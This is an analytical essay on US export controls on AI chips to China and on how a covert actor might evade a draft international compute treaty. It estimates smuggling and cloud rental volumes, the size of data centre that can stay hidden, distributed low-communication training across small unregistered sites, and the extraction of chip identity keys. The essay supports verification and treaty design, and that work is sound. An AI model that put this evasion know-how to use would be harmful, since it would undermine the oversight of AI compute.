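American export controls are the nearest thing so far to hardening around AI computing power. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has rewritten the rules several times since. Unlike a treaty, the controls don't have China's agreement, so a Chinese company that gets around them usually breaks no Chinese law. They restrict the sale of chips much more than their use. Most responses to the controls were also legal under American law, which makes them more like the cruisers that navies built after the Washington treaty than like Iraq's hidden separators.

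Chinese developers had to obtain chips but, unlike a covert project, they could run them openly and sell the models they trained.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from April 2026, adds up the computing power available to Chinese companies from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Relative to lawful foreign purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.0 |
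| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 1.0 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 2.2 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 6.1 |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI companies seem to need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

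### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The 2022 rules set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department restricted both chips in October 2023. Together they provided about 155,000 H100-equivalents in one year, two and a half times as much computing power as Chinese companies had bought in the two years before the controls. The first rules didn't prevent this increase, though stronger chips and rising demand explain much of it.

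The 2023 rules had a larger effect. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time. Chinese companies made up for this by buying 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted that chip too, in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they paid almost $18 billion for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $80,000 each. In the smuggling cases that Epoch lists, the manufacturer's price of an H100 was about $25,000. The redesigned chip therefore let Chinese companies keep buying legally, but at more than three times the price for the same arithmetic speed.

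This overstates the harm to China, because the H20 has a lot of fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. The rule made training expensive but limited the everyday use of AI much less.

Redesigned chips account for about 400,000 of the 463,000 H100-equivalents that China bought lawfully from abroad. Redesigning chips would gain less under the 2025 draft treaty, where seven H20s would count as one H100.

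### Smuggling

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, thought that smugglers were taking relatively few chips to China but expected the number to grow. Epoch AI compares the main estimates since then. All are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
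| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's total is about half of what China obtained through lawful imports and domestic production combined.

The ranges are wide because most of the evidence comes from a few alleged cases. Epoch lists 12, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of that total.

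In the larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro in March 2026 over servers worth about $2.5 billion, which they say went to a front company in Southeast Asia. The only amount they explicitly say reached China is $510 million worth, although the indictment also describes most of the front company's orders as diverted there.

The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find about 50,000 of them in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the two companies are right, the known total of alleged smuggling falls by about two fifths.

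Epoch then guesses how much smuggling has gone unnoticed by assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its export-side estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies roughly 130,000 in known cases after it discounts the doubtful ones. The total would be about 160,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had found 10%.

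Epoch's other method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Reporters were able to find more than 70 of these dealers because selling the chips is legal in China. Finding them would be much harder if China had signed a treaty and was policing its own market, or was hiding a project of its own.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, some of those servers may not contain AI chips, and the two countries may classify shipments differently. The check also depends on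 Chinese customs officers recording what arrives, which they would have no reason to do for a secret government project.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent figure: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per H100, that is at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so the extra year of smuggling may explain part of the difference.

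Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description from Nvidia's perspective, because smuggled chips make up only 3% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch's median estimate, but they make up about a third of China's.

Smuggling also seems to have responded to the rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned, and black-market demand appeared to weaken when the United States lifted the ban. However, Nvidia's much faster B200 had just become widely available, so smuggling might have been high in those months anyway.

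In Epoch's estimate, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers had moved to the newest models. There is some demand for older chips, though the orders on record are tiny. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a Chinese state institute that awarded a contract including four A100s and a maritime university that wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards. These patterns bear on the fear that evaders will turn to legacy chips, since they have little reason to do so as long as smuggled new chips are no easier to trace than old ones.

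Smuggled chips are expensive to buy and keep running. Epoch notes they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia won't service large clusters of them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can service them.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips in other countries over the internet instead of importing them, either by renting them or by having a partner build a data centre for them. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. The largest projects are in Southeast Asia, including one in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

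ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents is very uncertain because cloud companies don't publish what their Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million.

Some of this is channel growth, since ByteDance serves customers worldwide and would have wanted data centres outside China even without the controls. But the controls gave every Chinese developer a reason to rent abroad, because the best chips were legal in Malaysia and illegal in China.

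Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts they can because signals take too long to travel. A developer can train a whole model inside one foreign data centre, so distance affects only how quickly it can send instructions and collect results. Chinese companies also seem to rely on foreign chips for new models. 정 (Jeong, 2026) says in the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad.

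### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is the main Chinese producer. ChinaTalk credits it with about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents, but these figures come from the chips' specifications, and it is unclear how well the hardware and software perform in practice.

Production is still small by American standards. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of market share, and a producer can have 90% of a market that is short of chips while making very few.

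China's government has pushed companies towards these chips by blocking foreign ones. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025. The United States then permitted sales of the stronger H200. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes hundreds of thousands of H200s lying idle in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them into the mainland. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered. Demand for foreign chips therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed amount that moves to whatever channel is open, and American controls aren't the only reason China has fewer of them.

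### The rules in late 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how new US licensing rules reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026 while Congress was considering limits on remote access. The United States still allows these sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there.

The biggest change came on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users of shops and social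 networks.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jeong gives this as about 750 H100s. Sites networked to share work count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit just by splitting a cluster.

The limit is still much higher than the draft treaty's 16 chips. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level the treaty bans, in about 16 days. The rule also leaves a gap at home, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

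The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those destined for American companies. It also formally abolishes an earlier rule, never enforced, that would have set up worldwide licensing. Smugglers could respond by routing chips through a sixth country, much as car thieves turned to models without a lock. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, but only after someone notices the new route.

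Congress may soon tighten chip export controls further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress hasn't yet passed. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and cover remote access. Another would restrict the machines that make chips. The third, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

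Several servers in known places can check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can't be more than about 600 km away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies a weak point in methods of this kind, the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine answer in the chip's place.

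Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. These measures will not find chips that smugglers have already delivered, and they give evaders their first good reason to prefer old chips over new ones.

Informants could help with both. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report chip smuggling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same for a treaty and cites the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, a case it settled for $415 million in 2016. Unlike a small state project, a smuggling network has many brokers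 whom such a sum might tempt.

### What a host country needs

The spread of Chinese computing into Southeast Asia shows how a developer might use a country outside an AI agreement. The host country needs chips, electricity, some staff, and a government willing to tolerate the consequences.

Most countries could supply enough electricity to exceed the treaty's compute limit. The servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity in total, so it was hard to believe that a little-known Bangkok company was using them all. But 10,000 H100s need only about 10 megawatts and could reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's ban threshold, in about four months. A site of this size is also harder to find than a 100-megawatt one.

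Staffing is even less of an obstacle, because the engineers who train the model can work from home. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

Chips are much harder to get. Jeong reports that after the November rule Nvidia told its suppliers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Damac, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied computing power to China's Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Nanos and colleagues write that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans. These reactions are from the first two weeks, but they suggest a host country without its own chip industry can lose its supply very quickly.

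However, it keeps the chips it already has. *Mechanisms to Verify* argues that export controls can make a later agreement easier, because concentrating chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. Here the controls partly did the opposite. They gave Chinese companies a reason to rent in Malaysia and its neighbours, which helped put large numbers of advanced chips in countries that a treaty would now have to include.

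The last requirement is a government that will tolerate the evasion. The Commerce Department threatens such countries with import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Southeast Asian governments have shown little willingness to resist this pressure. Singapore is prosecuting the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company, for allegedly running a smuggling operation, which he denies. A government already under heavy sanctions has less to lose but would also have trouble getting chips.

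European card fraud is far more common where the recipient's payment company is outside the area with strict checks. A thief can use a stolen card number in any country that accepts it, but an AI developer needs a country that already has chips or can make them. If China stayed outside an agreement, it could make its own chips and supply other countries. Huawei's output for 2026 would be 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, like the slightly older B200. That would be enough for thousands of clusters above the draft treaty's limit. If China and the United States both joined, and Taiwan cooperated, the remaining countries would have only their existing chips and whatever smugglers could bring them.

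### Whether the controls diverted computing power or reduced it

The case that the controls mostly diverted computing power rests on how much China obtained despite them. Jeong cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 24% of the computing power used by Chinese AI companies comes from remote access and 22% from smuggled chips. Grunewald also puts their combined share at almost half. Together with the redesigned chips and Huawei's growth, these figures make the controls look easy to get around.

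The opposite case rests on China's shortage of chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents gives China about an eighth of the world's total, even though it is one of the two leading AI countries. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which reports on a visit to Chinese companies, concludes that shortages are holding them back. The black-market prices support this, since buyers would not pay double for chips they could easily get elsewhere.

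Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how much computing power China would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe that. Using ChinaTalk's figures, and assuming that Chinese factories would have made the same number of chips either way, the possibilities look like this:

| China's share of world computing power without controls | Lawful foreign purchases lost | Share replaced by smuggling and remote access | Net reduction |
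|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, as now | 1.5 million | All of it | None |
| 20% | 2.6 million | 56% | 1.2 million |
| 30% | 4.6 million | 32% | 3.2 million |

The first row is hard to believe, given the shortages and the prices. The controls seem more likely to have reduced China's total substantially, while smugglers and cloud companies replaced between a third and a half of the loss, or a little more. Even this overstates the controls' effect, because Beijing itself turned away some of the chips.

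It was also a weak test of enforcement. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025, according to Jeong. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress pays for them, 65 a year later. Evaders hadn't yet met a serious obstacle, as with American card fraud, where copied magnetic stripes kept working for years after chip cards arrived.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates what serious enforcement would achieve. If the United States closed off smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200s, its lead in computing power over China would double in 2027, from six times to 12. After that, the result depends on Chinese factories:

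| American computing power relative to China's in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access allowed through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes analysts who expect the same. In the worst case for the controls, strict enforcement itself makes Chinese production grow fast. The comparison is then between the top left and bottom right of the table, which both show a fivefold American lead by 2030. The controls would have given the United States a larger lead for a few years and left China with a chip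 industry that nobody outside the country could cut off.

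## Engineering estimates of covert AI work on small clusters and legacy chips

Export controls can slow the supply of new chips to a covert project, but they don't reveal the chips it already has. The work those chips could do depends on how large a site can be before inspectors notice it and how well several small sites can work together. Engineers have measured parts of this on real systems, but the rest comes from models, some of which extrapolate far beyond any experiment.

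### How large a site can stay hidden

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is what makes a data centre look different from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this equipment changes with the size of the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
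| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small stands out. A site a tenth as powerful has the same kind of chillers as a hotel, which makes its cooling less conspicuous.

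The belief that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts rests mainly on one small test. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better than this publicly available program.

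Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. Inspectors who searched the records for steady loads of 10 megawatts would therefore get a list of places to visit but wouldn't know which of them had AI chips. They would also need the electricity company's help, which a government hiding its own project could refuse.

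All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to hide. That range is a judgement, since nobody has tested detection against a government that was hiding a data centre.

Sales records cover far more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it searched only for the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s on average, they would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

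The draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find, so a government prepared to break the registration rule might not need to scatter its chips. A single building with 1,000 chips would be hard to tell from an ordinary business, and by Scher and colleagues' figures it would exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

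Sites below the limit have a different advantage. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if one were discovered, the evader could deny that it was part of anything larger.

### What one small cluster can do

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of peak speed, sixteen H100s would perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years corresponds to 50% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast but less precise.

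One such cluster is of little use for training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need 330 years to do that much computation.

Even a patient evader has a reason not to train for five years. While he waits, chips and algorithms improve and rivals' budgets grow, so somebody who starts later can finish with a better model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

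T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

With recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. For a world under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending, which makes T about two years. A treaty that slowed everyone else would therefore make slow covert training more worthwhile. But two years is still much less than five, so an evader would have to join several clusters of this size to pass 10^24 FLOP.

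### What training loses when sites are far apart

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they average their corrections to keep the copies identical, which requires very fast connections. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this requirement for a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Keeping the chips busy even half the time would require links between sites of about 105 gigabits per second, more than 300 times the average American home's download speed.

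A method from Google called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the bandwidth needed between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change since the last exchange. A central program averages the changes and sends back an updated model. In simulation, the required bandwidth falls to 1.4 gigabits per second if the sites exchange changes every 100 steps.

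The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is usually worse than a model trained in one place. Charles and colleagues measured this in real training runs, with exchanges every 30 steps. The figures are changes in the model's prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text:

| Separate copies | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
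|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.19% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.29% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | – |

The method works better for larger models, which makes verification harder. With two copies of the model, it beats ordinary training. That gain comes from the averaging procedure rather than from splitting the work, since the same procedure also improves a model trained with only one copy.

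Even these small percentages matter, because developers have to use a lot of extra computation to remove a small amount of error. In Charles and colleagues' results for ordinary training, error is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.095. Computation grows with the square of model size, because larger models also need more text. By that formula, a developer would need about 26% more computation to make up for the 1.1% penalty with eight copies, and about 6% more for the 0.29% penalty with four. The penalty at 2.4 billion parameters more than triples between four copies and eight, so it could be large with hundreds of copies, but these experiments don't show how large.

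The best test outside a single company's network is a model trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained this 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. An average of 17 participants contributed to each update, using connections no faster than good home broadband. They compressed their updates to less than a hundredth of the original size. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier internet run, with a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82%.

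That 94.5% doesn't account for any learning lost because the copies drifted apart. The best available evidence on that loss is the quality of the finished model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the model scored 80.6% and Llama scored 84.3%. Distance clearly didn't ruin the result, although the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two models learned from different data.

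Each of the volunteers' sites was large enough to need registration under the draft treaty, with at least eight B200s, together equivalent to about 20 H100s. Rahman puts the whole run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and describes it as the largest published run of its kind as of spring 2026. That total is about half the draft treaty's limit and less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5. Newer frontier models have probably used even more compute than GPT-5.

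Distributed runs can also survive the loss of a site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets training continue without waiting for every site to report. In real tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, eight separate groups of chips produced a model about as good as one trained the ordinary way.

Google researchers simulated a hypothetical system of 1.2 million chips, with each chip assumed to fail once a year on average. When the chips were split into eight separate groups, the system spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best ordinary method. Google developed the method for its own unreliable hardware, but it would also help an evader continue working after inspectors closed one site.

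### Countermeasures against scattered sites

Rahman combined results like these in a simulator and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site too small to require registration, though this would cost much more than using one data centre.

This finding comes from modelling and goes well beyond the evidence. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and Rahman extends them to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the evader has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs. But most of his extrapolations are deliberately pessimistic about how well distributed training works, and Lidin and colleagues' run performed better than several of them predicted. His general conclusion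 is therefore more reliable than the exact costs.

Rahman works for MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty, and he assesses several ways to close the gap. These ratings are his judgements:

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
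| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman's main change to the treaty is a *memory limit*. The original draft limits only a cluster's speed, but Rahman would also require registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site must hold a whole copy of the model in its chips' memory, along with other numbers that the training method uses. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so under the original draft a site full of them could hold a large model and still be exempt.

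This would reduce the largest model that an unregistered site could hold by more than 60%. An evader could train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split one model between sites that would have to exchange data constantly. A standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so most university laboratories would be unaffected.

MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper gives the same increase in sites but puts the added cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of estimates come from the same simulator, so they don't independently confirm each other.

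As in the earlier payoff model, a 50% cost increase could stop an evader with little to gain but would hardly matter to a government that valued success highly.

Chip registries are useful even against training spread across scattered sites. Distributed training wastes computation, so an evader needs more chips in total than he would in one building, and he has to keep the extra chips off the register too. If most chips also reported their location, a large number going silent at once would be a warning sign.

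Scattered sites also need more people, because somebody has to install and repair the machines at each one. Suppose a project employs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is more than 99%, compared with less than 10% for a project of ten people.

But 1% may be far too high for a police state. If one person in 27,000 talked, roughly as in Iraq's enrichment programme, the chance of a report from 500 people would be about 2%. A government can also choose loyal staff and avoid telling technicians what the machines are for. These problems support Rahman's low rating for whistleblower programmes against states.

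Inspections depend on such tips because there are too many possible sites to visit. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, visiting 10,000 data centres would take more than 500 years. Once inspectors find one site, however, its equipment and records may lead them to others. Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites at the same time, since a run designed to tolerate failures could continue after losing one.

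Inspection rights also help only if countries use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries request short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no country has ever done so.

### What legacy chips can still do

Two of the strongest proposals for controlling new chips, location checks and licences that expire unless an authority renews them, need security features inside the chip. Rahman notes that existing chips don't have these mechanisms and that engineers can't add them unless suitable firmware is already in place. Protection would therefore spread as owners retired their old chips.

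Old chips also remain useful alongside new ones. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest before they added further delays. The model performed about as well as one trained with all the groups waiting for each other. An evader could therefore use hidden old chips to add to work done on registered ones.

A verifier can still monitor old chips that their owners declare. Baker and colleagues describe devices that attach to the outside of a machine and record its network traffic or power use. They say some of these devices would work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, and much of the technology has yet to be built or tested.

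Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran an early test on four A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. They measured 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between two machines during ordinary training, and less than a thousandth of that when the machines ran finished models. A limit of one megabyte per second would have made their training runs impractically slow, but a verifier can install such a limit only on machines it knows about.

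The A100 also shows why memory matters. The 80-gigabyte version has as much memory as an H100 but slightly less than a third of its speed, so a group of A100s with the same total speed as 16 H100s has about three times as much memory. Rahman's limit would put such a group on the register if its owner declared it or inspectors found it.

Electricity is unlikely to make old chips too expensive for a covert project. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100 is about three times as fast, so the A100 uses about 1.8 times as much energy per operation. At 40% of peak speed, 10^24 FLOP would take about 890 megawatt-hours on A100s and 490 on H100s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $40,000, before cooling and other equipment. That is less than a tenth of what 16 H100s cost in 2025. The extra heat may be a bigger problem for an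 evader than the added cost of electricity.

It is less clear how long old chips will keep working. The best public evidence on reliability comes from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a cluster of 16 chips would stop about once every four months, and one of 1,000 about every two days. Many such faults need only a restart or a new cable, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how long chips last. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and Rahman still prices one at $7,000 in 2026, which suggests buyers expect it to work for some time.

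A verifier probably can't just wait for hidden chips to wear out. Suppose 15% of a hidden stock fails each year while algorithms improve by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a treaty. The stock's effective capacity to produce models would still grow by about 28% a year. A third of the chips would have to fail each year to keep that capacity constant.

A full declaration at the start is therefore very important. If the verifier tracks all new chips, hidden stocks can only shrink, and the verifier has to search for missing chips only once. MIRI expects countries to locate and begin tracking "a very large percentage" of existing chips when the treaty starts. But even if declarations covered 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16 if each chip equalled an H100.

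Most of those chips would probably be broken, miscounted or spread among many owners. But ordinary bookkeeping errors could hide a deliberate diversion of a few thousand chips. A verifier could reduce these errors by comparing each declaration with the manufacturer's sales records and asking for proof when an owner says a chip was destroyed. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to reconcile, because their paperwork lists the wrong owner or country.

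### Underwater sites and small experiments

Some researchers worry that a government could put a data centre under the sea, where the building is hidden from satellites and cold water removes the heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that a wealthy state could probably run 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but with large costs and delays.

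The main obstacle to an underwater site is repair. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair the ones that failed, and large training runs require frequent work on cables and connectors. Meta's training run was interrupted about every three hours. An underwater site would need a lot of spare equipment or regular visits by ship.

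Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables an underwater site would need. Once the site was running, its heat would probably not be detectable at the surface in most open coastal waters, and a listening device might have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. These calculations are rough, since nobody has built an underwater site of this size. Teague and colleagues think an underground site or a disguised industrial building is a more likely choice.

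Research on algorithms is an alternative to a large training run that needs much less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform that much computation in under four days. Such experiments fall below both the draft treaty's registration limit and its 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

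However, many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at scale. A covert group limited to small experiments could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which were worth using. Testing them at scale would require more chips, which would make the group easier to detect.

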